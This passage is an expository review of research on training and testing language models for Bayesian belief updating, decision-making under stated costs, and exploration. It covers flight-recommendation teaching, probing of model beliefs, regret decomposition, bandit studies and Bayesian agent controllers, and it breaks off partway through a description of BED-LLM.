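Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 6,240 conversations, ten for each simulated user. In Bayesian teaching, the program acts as the assistant and often recommends the wrong flight in the early rounds. In oracle teaching, the assistant has access to the user's preferences and always recommends the flight the user wants. Both methods train the model to predict the assistant's words with the usual cross-entropy loss.

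The researchers then tested the models on flights, hotels and web shopping. In the shopping task, a user looks for real products with certain attributes, such as a machine-washable shirt. The models had no training on hotels or shopping. The table shows accuracy after five rounds. The reference in the last column is the Bayesian program for flights and hotels and, for shopping, the same model trained directly on that task.

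| Task | Model | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% |
| | Llama | 38% | 62% | 75% | 81% |
| | Qwen | 37% | 53% | 68% | 81% |
| Hotels | Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% |
| | Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% | 81% |
| | Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% | 81% |
| Shopping | Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% |
| | Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% | 82% |
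| | Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% | 81% |

Bayesian teaching performed better in all nine comparisons, although Qwen's three-point advantage in shopping was not statistically significant. On flights, Gemma was right 57% of the time after one round of evidence, almost the same as the program, and fell behind only as the evidence accumulated.

The researchers also recruited 500 people to act as users, who chose the flight that fit their stated preferences only about 60% of the time. With these users, the Bayesian-taught models outperformed the program. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that language models handle noise better. But the program assumes that users never make mistakes. It assigns zero probability to any preferences that conflict with a single choice, so one careless choice can permanently rule out the user's true preferences. A program that allowed for mistakes would be a fairer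 comparison.

### Why wrong guesses can teach more than true answers

Training a model on the program's guesses works better than training it on the true answers, even though the guesses are often wrong. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that the guesses are the best conclusions from the evidence so far, while the true answers also depend on preferences that the conversation hasn't yet revealed.

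Suppose the conversation implies a 60% chance that the user will choose Flight 1 and a 40% chance of Flight 2. The program recommends Flight 1 whenever this evidence comes up. The oracle recommends Flight 2 in 40% of the cases, though nothing in the conversation distinguishes them from the rest. In a sample of five cases with this evidence, there is a 32% chance that the oracle recommends Flight 2 more often than Flight 1, so a model that learns from a few examples could easily learn to recommend the less likely flight.

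With unlimited examples, this disadvantage would disappear. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so a model trained on true answers would reach its lowest expected loss by predicting the Bayesian probabilities, 0.6 for Flight 1 and 0.4 for Flight 2. Oracle teaching would then be the better method, because the program's recommendations don't show how close the decision was and would teach the model to give Flight 1 a probability of 1.

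The advantage of Bayesian teaching may therefore lie largely in less noisy targets. Let Y be 1 if the user chooses Flight 1 and 0 otherwise, and let p(h) be the probability of that choice given the conversation h. By the law of total variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(p(h)\bigr)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(h)\,(1-p(h))\bigr]$$

The last term, 0.24 in the example, is the noise that remains once the conversation is known. A teacher that supplied p(h) instead of Y would remove it. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) uses this law to explain why training on the true probabilities has lower variance than training on single outcomes. In experiments in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026), models learned more accurately and more steadily from Bayesian teachers than from ordinary ones, which supports the idea. According to *A Statistical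 Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, which may not be the most accurate one. The flight program supplies its top choice instead of probabilities, but that choice is also almost free of noise because, apart from ties, it depends only on the conversation.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the mistakes themselves helped, perhaps by preventing the model from memorizing its training data. They repeated oracle teaching with 40% of the answers replaced by random wrong ones, roughly the program's error rate. Gemma then reached only 45%, compared with 61% after ordinary oracle teaching, so mistakes as such don't help. But random mistakes also add noise, so the noise explanation predicts this result too. The researchers also mention that more training examples brought no significant improvement. If that was true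 of oracle teaching, noise can't be the whole explanation, unless the increase in examples was small.

The two sets of conversations also differ in whether they contain corrections, which could matter. The oracle is never wrong, so its users never correct it. A model trained on its conversations makes mistakes when tested, and must then learn from corrections, which it never saw in training. The conversations with random errors contain corrections, but their targets are also noisier, so we can't separate the two effects. A cleaner experiment would keep the program's conversations but train the model to predict the user's true choice instead of the program's guess.

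An exact Bayesian program can be a worse teacher than an approximate one. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate Bayesian programs that choose questions and update on the answers. One task was to work out three hidden logic circuits by testing them. A program with exact updates and one with slightly approximate updates both solved every case. The model that imitated the exact program's actions solved 64% of cases, while the one that imitated the approximate program's actions solved 92%. The researchers suspect that the exact program's way of choosing between equally good questions made its behaviour harder to predict. They trained each model only once, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

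### Tests inside the trained models

A model could imitate the program's recommendations without having similar beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internals of the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, mainly Gemma. They set four increasingly demanding requirements: the model must act like the program, represent the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes, use those beliefs when it recommends a flight, and compute its choice from them as the program does.

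| Requirement | Measure | Oracle-taught | Bayesian-taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | Agreement with the program's recommendation | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Represents | KL divergence of probed beliefs from the program's (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Uses | Correct response to an injected belief (0.5 if the model never changes its answer) | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Computes | Agreement when the program's rule chooses a flight from the model's probed beliefs | 0.78 | 0.86 |

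When the Bayesian-taught model disagreed with the program, it tended to favour the program's second choice, giving it an average probability of 52%, compared with 17% for the last choice. The oracle-taught model gave these choices 48% and 26%. Reordering the first four rounds made no significant difference to how often either model agreed with the program. A Bayesian should likewise be unaffected by the order of evidence when that order is irrelevant, but other researchers found sensitivity to order with coin flips.

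For the second requirement, the researchers trained linear probes to read the program's credences about each feature from each model's activations. The untrained model's probed beliefs diverged from the program's about as much as an even spread of credence over the five possible weights would, which is 0.62 to 0.77 depending on the feature. In both trained models, accurate beliefs appeared in the middle layers.

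Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether the models' beliefs affect their recommendations by replacing those beliefs. They averaged the activations from the 500 conversations in which the program was most confident that the user liked, say, short flights. They then blended this average into the activations for a new conversation, across eight layers and 33 tokens. The new belief should change the recommendation for some sets of flights but not others, and the score in the table averages the model's accuracy on the two groups. The Bayesian-taught model usually responded correctly, while the oracle-taught model did little better than a model that ignored the new belief. However, the researchers chose the layers and tokens that worked best for the Bayesian-taught model, which may have put the oracle-taught model at a disadvantage.

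The oracle-taught model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when it was given the Bayesian-taught model's beliefs, and the Bayesian-taught model's score fell from 0.77 to 0.61 when it was given the oracle-taught model's beliefs. Better beliefs therefore account for part of the difference. But the oracle-taught model still scored well below 0.77 with the better beliefs, so it must also make less use of them.

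The last test supports the same point. When the program's decision rule chose flights using the beliefs probed from the oracle-taught model, agreement with the program rose from 0.69 to 0.78, so the model's activations contained information that its own recommendations didn't reflect. For the Bayesian-taught model, agreement rose only from 0.84 to 0.86.

Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that Bayesian teaching makes a model as Bayesian as its beliefs allow, but not a genuine Bayesian decision maker. The taught model chooses almost as well as the program's rule would with the same beliefs, so most of its remaining errors come from the beliefs. It isn't fully Bayesian because those beliefs are only approximately right and replacing them doesn't always change its recommendation as it should.

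The first half of this verdict depends on the probe, because a linear probe may miss some of the information in the activations. If a better probe recovered more accurate beliefs, the model would be leaving more of its information unused than the two-point gap suggests.

The verdict also fits Gemma and Llama better than Qwen. In the Bayesian-taught Qwen, injected beliefs had almost no effect, and the program's rule scored seven points higher than the model's own choices, about the same gain as in the oracle-taught version. Qiu and colleagues had also found that although Bayesian teaching raised Qwen's accuracy on flights from 37% to 68%, recommendations based on its stated beliefs about the user remained close to chance. Qwen may have learned to recommend flights without using the beliefs these methods can find.

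Another experiment tested how the Bayesian-taught Gemma combines evidence. A Bayesian can update after every round and carry the posterior forward, or keep all the evidence and calculate the posterior once at the end. Both methods give the same answer, but they require information to flow differently through a network. The researchers blocked parts of the model's attention to allow only one kind of flow at a time. Agreement with the program fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when the model could only gather the evidence at the end, and to 0.56 when it could only pass beliefs from round to round. The model seems to rely more on using all the earlier choices at the end than on a running posterior.

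If inaccurate beliefs are the main limitation, training could target them directly. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on the program's most probable set of preferences instead of its recommendations. Gemma then described users' preferences well, but its recommendations were only 55% accurate. Training on both preferences and recommendations raised accuracy to 78%, slightly higher than training on recommendations alone.

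Li and colleagues had their model write out the program's beliefs before each action. In a task where the model compares films with a user and then recommends a new one, it found the user's favourite 35% of the time with written beliefs and 9% without them. In the circuit task, written beliefs made almost no difference to the model that imitated the approximate program, because the test results already gave most of the answer. Writing beliefs down seems to help most when the final decision requires a further calculation.

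### Teaching with thousands of programs

The flight program solves only one kind of problem. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) generates a new program for every training scenario. A language model writes a short scenario, such as a series of team matches on one day, with questions about how skilled a player is or who would win the next match. It then writes a probabilistic program that specifies how hidden quantities such as skill and effort produce the results. Running inference on the program gives a posterior for each answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

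The model being trained learns the whole posterior. If p_k is the program's probability for the answer k, and p̂_k the model's probability for the corresponding number token, the loss is

$$-\sum_{k} p_k \ln \hat p_k$$

If the program assigns a probability of 0.2 to an answer of 70, the model learns to assign the same probability. This training target includes the program's uncertainty, unlike a recommended flight.

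The researchers produced about 15,000 scenarios and 60,000 questions on sports, healthcare and general topics, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B. Llama's answers moved closer to the programs' answers even for patterns of results that it hadn't seen in training. A version trained only on sports also improved on healthcare. On sports scenarios, Llama's answers accounted for 78% of the variation in people's average judgments, up from 51%.

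The training also improved calibration on ordinary multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.281 to 0.112, while its accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.2%. Training on the average of each posterior, with the same scenarios, lowered ECE only to 0.216. Neither target contains random noise, so the better result must come from the information about uncertainty that the average leaves out.

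In another comparison, the researchers ran the programs forward and trained a model on single simulated outcomes instead of calculated posteriors. These targets are noisy because each outcome, like one of the oracle's true answers, is correct in that case but partly a matter of chance. Simulation takes so little compute that the researchers could generate hundreds of times as many examples. On outside benchmarks, this model was less accurate than the one trained on posteriors, but about as well calibrated or better. After a temperature adjustment, the model trained on posteriors was better calibrated. This roughly fits the theory that a large supply of noisy answers can make up for much of their noise, though the comparison changed the amount of data and the kind of target at the same time.

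These posteriors are correct only if the program is a sensible description of the scenario. In one example, a pickleball pair wins comfortably in calm morning weather and later loses narrowly to other opponents in high wind. The model has to estimate the probability that the pair would comfortably win a rematch on a calm morning, and the target answer is 0. Zhang and colleagues were surprised that Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were further from the programs' answers than the untrained Llama's were. But a scenario usually doesn't specify details such as how much skill varies between players, so the program has to include assumptions about them. Some of Gemini's errors may have come from different but reasonable assumptions.

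### How far the skill transfers

In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), two of the researchers behind the flight study, suggest that language models can "internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference". Their main evidence is the tests on hotels and shopping, which show real transfer, but to fairly similar tasks.

The hotel task has the same mathematical structure as the flight task, with four features and 624 users. Only the features and their possible values change. The program's accuracy stays at 81%, but the Bayesian-taught models do 9 to 10 points worse than on flights, so some of what they learned must have been specific to flights.

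Shopping is a harder test because the products have long descriptions and the users' goals don't fit a short list of weights. This also means there is no exact posterior to compare with, so higher accuracy doesn't prove better updating. Between the first and last rounds, Llama's accuracy rose 13 points after Bayesian teaching and 14 after oracle teaching. Qwen's rose 10 and 9, and Gemma's 14 and 11. Most of the advantage of Bayesian teaching over oracle teaching was present after one round. The Bayesian-taught models may have learned more from the user's first choice, or they may have been better at matching products to preferences.

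All three tasks also require the same kind of inference, from a user's choices to the user's tastes. Attempts at more distant transfer have been less successful. Li and colleagues trained models on two of their three tasks (circuits, films and guessing a secret word) and tested them on the third. In all three combinations, the models did no better than an untrained model. Zhang and colleagues tested their Llama, which they had trained on thousands of varied programs, on the flight task. The training made it less confident in its recommendations, and its ECE fell from 0.467 to 0.218. But it was hardly any better at inferring what users wanted, with accuracy rising only from 37.8% to 39.3%.

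Every model trained in these studies has between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model. Larger models can already calculate exact posteriors with reasoning and code when the prompt supplies the probabilities, so they may not need Bayesian teaching for a problem like the flight task, though it could still save them thousands of tokens of calculation. Bayesian teaching would be more valuable on problems where nobody can write a program to calculate the exact posterior, but so far the evidence that it helps on such problems comes mainly from web shopping. A stronger test would be to train a reasoning model on flights and then give it an unrelated problem with a known posterior, such as diagnosing a disease from a series of imperfect tests.

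## Do better beliefs lead to better decisions?

Better beliefs improve a decision only if the model uses them. The Gemma model that Qiu and colleagues trained on users' preferences alone, for example, described those preferences well but often recommended the wrong flight. To measure how much of a bad decision comes from a bad belief, researchers need problems with a known probability and a known penalty for each mistake. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such problems in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* and separated the penalty due to a model's stated beliefs from the penalty due to how it used them.

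### The cost of a wrong belief

Let p be the true probability of an event, and let ℓ(a, 1) and ℓ(a, 0) be the costs of action a if the event happens and if it doesn't. The expected cost of the action is

$$L(a,p)=p\,\ell(a,1)+(1-p)\,\ell(a,0)$$

Regret is the expected cost of the model's action minus that of the best action. If the model reports a probability q, write a_p for the best action given p, and a_q for the action that would be best if q were correct. Then

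$$\underbrace{L(a,p)-L(a_p,p)}_{\text{total regret}}=\underbrace{L(a_q,p)-L(a_p,p)}_{\text{belief loss}}+\underbrace{L(a,p)-L(a_q,p)}_{\text{optimization residual}}$$

Suppose a forecaster must decide whether to issue a hail warning. A false alarm carries a loss of 7 and a missed storm a loss of 3. If the probability of hail is p, the expected loss is 7(1 − p) with a warning and 3p without one, so warning is better when p is above 0.7. If p is 0.75, the expected loss is 1.75 with a warning and 2.25 without. A model that reports 0.65 and acts on it issues no warning, for a regret of 0.5. A report of 0.85 is equally far off but causes no regret, because it leads to the same decision as the true probability.

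| Reported probability | Model's action | Belief loss | Residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | No warning | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.85 | Warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | Warning | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.85 | No warning | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The residual is negative when the model makes better decisions than its reported belief implies. This can happen by luck, or because the model acts on a different belief from the one it reports.

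A wrong belief causes a loss only if the threshold τ lies between p and q. The loss is then 10 × |p − τ|, which doesn't depend on q, so a report of 0.10 would also have led to a loss of 0.5. If the two costs always add up to 10 and every threshold is equally likely, the average belief loss is 5(p − q)². The average loss is 0.05 for an error of 10 percentage points and 0.80 for an error of 40 points. Squared error, which the Brier score uses, is therefore a sensible measure for someone who doesn't yet know which decisions a forecast will serve, but a large improvement in the Brier score may make no difference to a particular decision.

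### Beliefs and costs in leading models

Sun and colleagues gave models tables of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and asked for the probability of a positive outcome in a new case. In separate conversations, they asked for a decision at each of nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. They divided each regret by the largest possible regret for that pair of costs, so the 0.5 in the hail example would count as 0.07.

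With at most one feature, a model only has to count. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning had zero regret at every threshold, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning. Regret appeared as the number of features grew. The table gives averages for five features.

| Model | Reasoning | Total regret | Belief loss | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
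| GPT-5.5 | None | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Medium | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | None | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | None | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

Without reasoning, most of these models' regret came from using the stated costs poorly. Reasoning improved GPT-5.4 Mini's decisions, halving its total regret, even though its reported beliefs got worse and its belief loss doubled. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest total regret in the table, and its decisions were better than its reported beliefs implied.

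The belief loss that remains with reasoning may come more from a different assumption about the data than from faulty updating. In these tables, the chance of a positive outcome depends only on how many features are present, but the prompt doesn't say so. Ten combinations have exactly two features present, and they share 50 rows, so a model that uses only exact matches has about five rows for each combination. When the researchers instead used the frequency among exact matches as the correct answer, average regret fell by 25%, and regret for GPT-5.5 with reasoning fell to about zero. GPT-5.5 seems to have counted exact matches correctly, but pooling rows with the same number of features present would have given a better estimate.

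Another check tested how well GPT-5.5 weighs the consequences of its decisions, separately from how well it forms beliefs. The researchers gave the model the probabilities it had reported earlier, without the evidence, and asked it to decide. With reasoning, it chose the action those probabilities implied every time. Without reasoning, it did so 88% of the time, about the same as when it had to work from the evidence. Better beliefs would not have fixed those errors, since the model made them even when it was given the probability.

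Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, also found that reasoning brought actions closer to beliefs. They used probes to read gpt-oss-20b's beliefs as it moved through a grid maze, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. They then calculated how much value the model lost by not taking the best action for its probed belief. Reasoning reduced this loss from 0.47 to 0.27, although the probed belief became less certain. This evidence is weaker than that from problems with stated costs, because the value estimates predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning. The probes also became much less accurate after reasoning, so some of the added uncertainty may come from the probes rather than the model.

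### Training beliefs, decisions or both

Sun and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B in four ways:

- **Beliefs only:** the reward is 1 − (q − p)², where p is the true probability.
- **Decisions only:** the reward is 1 minus the total regret, and the model never has to state a probability.
- **Both, separately:** half the examples reward beliefs and half reward decisions.
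- **Both, in sequence:** the model states a probability, then sees the costs and chooses. The reward for the choice depends on whether it fits the stated probability, not on whether it is best given the true one.

They did this in three domains. The first used the five-feature tables. In the second, the language model read descriptions of seven weather variables and decided whether to issue a hail warning, and an expert-designed forecasting model supplied the true probability. In the third, the language model read AI-written clinical notes about simulated patients and decided whether to investigate further for a respiratory infection.

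The researchers asked each model for its belief and its decision in two formats, either in separate conversations or in a single conversation with the belief first. The table shows changes from the untrained model, and more negative numbers are better.

| Domain | Training | Belief loss | Total regret, separate conversations | Total regret, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Beliefs | −0.045 | −0.031 | −0.046 |
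| | Decisions | −0.013 | −0.015 | −0.010 |
| | Both, separately | −0.048 | −0.042 | −0.042 |
| | Both, in sequence | −0.046 | −0.041 | −0.046 |
| Hail | Beliefs | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| | Decisions | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| | Both, separately | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| | Both, in sequence | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |
| Clinical notes | Beliefs | −0.079 | −0.025 | −0.037 |
| | Decisions | −0.035 | −0.180 | −0.073 |
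| | Both, separately | −0.069 | −0.153 | −0.089 |
| | Both, in sequence | −0.076 | −0.042 | −0.114 |

The hail results are the clearest example of better beliefs doing little to improve decisions. Training on beliefs cut belief loss by 0.125, but when the model reported its belief and made its decision in separate conversations, total regret fell by only 0.024 because the residual rose by 0.101. The model learned to report better probabilities but made decisions much as before. When its report was still in the conversation, most of the improvement carried over to the decision. Training in sequence had the same limitation, since it taught the model to act on a reported probability it could see.

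Training on decisions improved the model's decisions more than its beliefs. When the model was asked for its belief and its decision in separate conversations, regret on the hail task fell by 0.184, while belief loss fell by only 0.020. When the model had to state a probability before deciding, regret fell by only 0.032. Part of this difference arises because the untrained model already decided better after stating a probability, which left less room for improvement.

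Sun and colleagues suggest that the decision-trained model may have learned a shortcut that bypasses belief formation. It may instead have formed better beliefs without learning to report them. To choose correctly at all nine thresholds, a model would have to locate the true probability to within about a tenth, whatever probability it reported. The decision-trained model also did better when the researchers added a third option, deferring the decision, even though it had trained with only two. In that test, its regret on clinical notes fell by 0.123, compared with 0.036 after belief training. A rule tied to the original two choices can't easily explain this improvement. Probes could help settle the question by showing whether the model's activations contain a better estimate than the one it reports.

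In a small test on the tables, belief training and both kinds of joint training helped about as much at new thresholds as at ones the model had seen. Decision training brought no clear gain at either. The main pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, with some exceptions. On the hail task, training Llama on beliefs raised its total regret in both formats, even though its belief loss fell.

Training on beliefs and decisions separately looks like the safest of the four methods for an agent that has to explain its advice as well as act, because it reduced both belief loss and regret in every domain and in both formats. But the true probabilities needed for these rewards are available only in simulated problems. With real patients or storms, the rewards would have to depend on outcomes, which are noisier.

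### The costs a model is given and the costs it acts on

A model may also have preferences of its own that compete with the costs in the prompt. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimated such preferences from medical decisions, using the same four models, datasets and choices (diagnose, rule out or defer) as in their earlier work on stated beliefs. The researchers took each model's stated probability q as its belief and looked for the costs that best explained its choices, assuming that it chose action a with probability

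$$P(a)=\frac{e^{-L(a,q)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-L(a',q)}}$$

The model is therefore more likely to choose actions with lower expected loss, but it doesn't always choose the one with the lowest. The ratios between the losses describe its preferences. For example, a model that had to choose between the two diagnoses and diagnosed illness whenever its credence exceeded 0.2 would be acting as if a miss were four times as bad as a false alarm.

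The models described their own preferences poorly. When GPT-5 stated the costs it would use, those costs predicted 58% of its decisions with high reasoning and only 24% with minimal reasoning. The estimated costs matched 75% and 82%, respectively, but they had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to those same decisions.

When the prompt stated the costs to use, the models' implied costs usually moved toward them, but often stopped short or went too far. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. These failures largely explain why the instructions helped less than they should have. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much a model would improve if it fully adopted the stated costs, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation was 0.91 when they used the costs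 the model seemed to have adopted.

Supplying the correct probability also unexpectedly made the models more willing to decide, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. If only their beliefs had changed, their decisions should have improved most where the original beliefs had done the most harm. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was slightly negative, at −0.26, but it rose to 0.75 once the researchers allowed for the greater willingness to decide.

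The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. The prompt tested whether a model would defer by asking whether it could make a decision about the patient. A model that answers no may only mean that it lacks enough information, and an explicit probability is a good reason to change that answer. The apparent change in the cost of deferring would then be weak evidence about the model's preferences. A prompt that offered a referral at a stated price would be a better test.

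### Choosing what to find out

Correct beliefs and correct costs are still not enough when an action also brings information. Suppose a player has ten presses and two buttons. Button A pays 1 point 60% of the time. Button B is new, and is equally likely to pay 80% or 30% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.55. A player who always takes the higher expected payoff will never press B and will earn 6 points on average. A player who tries B once, stays with it if it pays and otherwise switches to A will earn

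$$0.55+9\,(0.55\times0.664+0.45\times0.6)\approx6.27$$

where 0.664 is B's expected payoff after one success. Both players start with the same correct beliefs, but the second gives up a little on the first press to learn something useful for the other nine. Researchers call this trade-off exploration versus exploitation, and a game with several such buttons a multi-armed bandit.

Early language models explored their options badly. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and the others did so 40% of the time. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 permanently stopped pressing the best button in more than 60% of runs. The only setup that worked well combined GPT-4 with written reasoning, a hint to explore and a summary of each button's results.

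Models did not always act on their own correct reasoning. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters ten buttons and 50 presses, and found that the models tried only about 65% of the buttons. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they still pressed the button that had given the highest rewards so far. Reinforcement learning made the models explore more, but still too little.

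Training on reward can also make an agent commit too early. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), bandit training lowered average regret, but the trained models permanently abandoned the best option more often than the original model. Early commitment can raise the average if it usually lands on a good option, even if more runs get stuck on a bad one. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained only to complete tasks in simulated households and similar settings explored narrowly and repeated themselves. Alternating that training with a direct reward for discovering places, objects and possible actions broadened their exploration and improved their later performance.

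Some apparent failures to explore come from a misleading prior. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three options that always returned 75, 50 or 25 points and changed only their names. When the names were random strings, Qwen3-32B's regret was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.15 of a standard algorithm that favours options it has tried less. When the best option was called "Highest" and the worst "Lowest", the regret was zero. When those two names were swapped, it rose to 0.79. A player who trusted the names would have little reason to try anything else after receiving 25 points, since that result doesn't show that a better option exists. The mistake is trusting the names too much when checking them takes so few tries. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was harder to mislead, with a regret of 0.27 in the same test.

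The best models of autumn 2026 explore some unfamiliar environments very well. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, and above 97% for leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by November. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. But its score depended on memory. Astra scored at most 62.7% when it kept only its own notes between moves, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning.

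The rules of these games are deterministic, so an action that works once will work again in the same situation. Laboratory measurements are noisy, so an agent must decide whether to retest a good result. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a fixed budget of simulated measurements. Three models spent most of it retesting candidates, while one trusted single readings too readily on an artificial dataset. On that dataset, a simple scripted strategy made a better final choice than any of the models.

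Experiments on proteins, chemical reactions and catalysts suggest that seeing past results helps keep models close to candidates they have already tested. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* examined five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With reasoning on, the models wrote about exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, but their choices clustered around earlier candidates, where there was least to learn. Telling them to explore made no difference. Giving them a statistical tool that estimated the uncertainty of each candidate helped somewhat. When the list of past results was also hidden, so that the models could learn from it only through the tool, they explored as much as a standard statistical method. The extra exploration didn't reliably lead to better discoveries, perhaps because staying close to known candidates is a good strategy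 on some of the datasets.

Agents can also keep gathering information after it stops being useful. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), search agents accurately recognized useless results but rarely stopped because of them. Even after judging five results in a row useless, most of the agents chose to stop and answer on at most 0.4% of questions. When the surrounding software enforced a stopping rule based on the agents' own judgments, each further useless result made the smaller agents 15 to 17 percentage points more likely to answer.

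Karim and Keon found a different cause for the excess retesting in their experiment. The models ran short of new candidates worth trying. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the retesting and, on real protein data, helped two of the models choose much better. More accurate beliefs about the tested candidates would not have given the models that list.

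## Should agents be trained toward Bayesian reasoning?

An agent that keeps searching after five useless results is making a poor decision about whether to gather more evidence. Under Bayesian decision theory, it should continue only if the expected benefit of more evidence outweighs the resources needed to get it. In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue that systems built from language models should follow this rule even if the models themselves don't. They propose a controller, a separate program that keeps probabilities for the facts that matter to a task. The controller uses these probabilities to decide which model or tool to consult next, and when to stop, act or ask a person.

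### When more evidence is worth its price

One of their examples is a controller for agents that write and check code. Suppose a new function has a probability of 0.8 of working. Releasing it scores 10 points if it works and loses 30 if it doesn't, while handing it to a human reviewer scores 0. Releasing it now scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points on average. The controller can instead give up 1 point to first run a checker that flags 90% of faulty functions and 10% of working ones. If it releases the function only when the checker doesn't flag it, and otherwise hands it to the reviewer, it scores 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 30 = 6.6 points on average before the 1-point deduction. The check is worth running because it adds 4.6 points, which is more than the deduction.

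If the checker finds nothing, the probability that the function works rises to 0.97. A second, independent checker of the same quality would then be useless, because even a flag would only bring the probability back to 0.8, where releasing the function is still the best choice. A controller that wrongly started at 0.99 would skip the first check for the same reason and lose 3.6 points on average.

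A controller's beliefs are also easy to inspect, because developers can record its probabilities and costs at every step. The controller calculates its choices from those numbers, whereas a language model may state one probability and act on another. Papamarkou and colleagues consider the objection that a few numbers could hide the reasoning in the agents' messages, and answer that the system can keep the messages too.

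Papamarkou and colleagues offer an argument and design patterns but no experiment. They acknowledge that there is little evidence that systems run by ordinary prompts are held back by a lack of explicit probabilities. They expect a Bayesian controller to help most when tasks are long, mistakes have serious consequences and many tools overlap.

### In the weights, in code or in an outer program

Developers could train Bayesian inference into a model's weights, as Bayesian teaching does. Tsvilodub and colleagues found usable beliefs inside a model trained this way, but they needed probes to read them, and such training has transferred poorly to very different problems. A reasoning model can instead set up each problem and compute the posterior with code. People can check the calculation, though the model may make different assumptions the next time. A program outside the model can apply the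 same update rule every time and carry probabilities from one conversation to another, but it needs a way to turn a message into evidence.

Papamarkou and colleagues would learn that step from past cases. If z is an agent's message, y the outcome, p₀(y) the outcome's usual frequency and q(y | z) its frequency after similar messages, the controller updates its belief r by

$$r_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;r_{\text{old}}(y)\left(\frac{q(y\mid z)}{p_0(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

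Suppose half of all past functions worked, but 75% of the ones a reviewing agent called "fine" worked. With α = 1, the word "fine" triples the odds that a new function works, which moves a probability of 0.8 to 0.92. With α = 0.5, it moves only to 0.87. A lower α suits agents that are unreliable or that repeat one another. The reviewing agent doesn't have to be calibrated, because the controller uses the 75% even if the agent always claims 99% certainty.

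The paper's suggested formula for α is flawed, however, because it lowers an agent's weight according to the agent's total logarithmic loss on the tasks where the controller consulted it. An agent with an average loss of 0.3 would have a total loss of 3 after ten tasks and 30 after 100, so its weight would fall the more often it was consulted. Using the average loss would avoid this.

### How BED-LLM chooses a question

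Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, built an outer program for asking questions. BED stands for Bayesian experimental design, the theory of choosing experiments by how much one expects to learn from them. Their main test was Twenty Questions, with one language model asking and another answering. Each round has five steps:

1. The questioning model lists candidates that might fit the replies so far. The program has the model estimate how probable each earlier reply would be if the candidate were correct. It discards candidates that make any reply too improbable and gives the rest equal credence.
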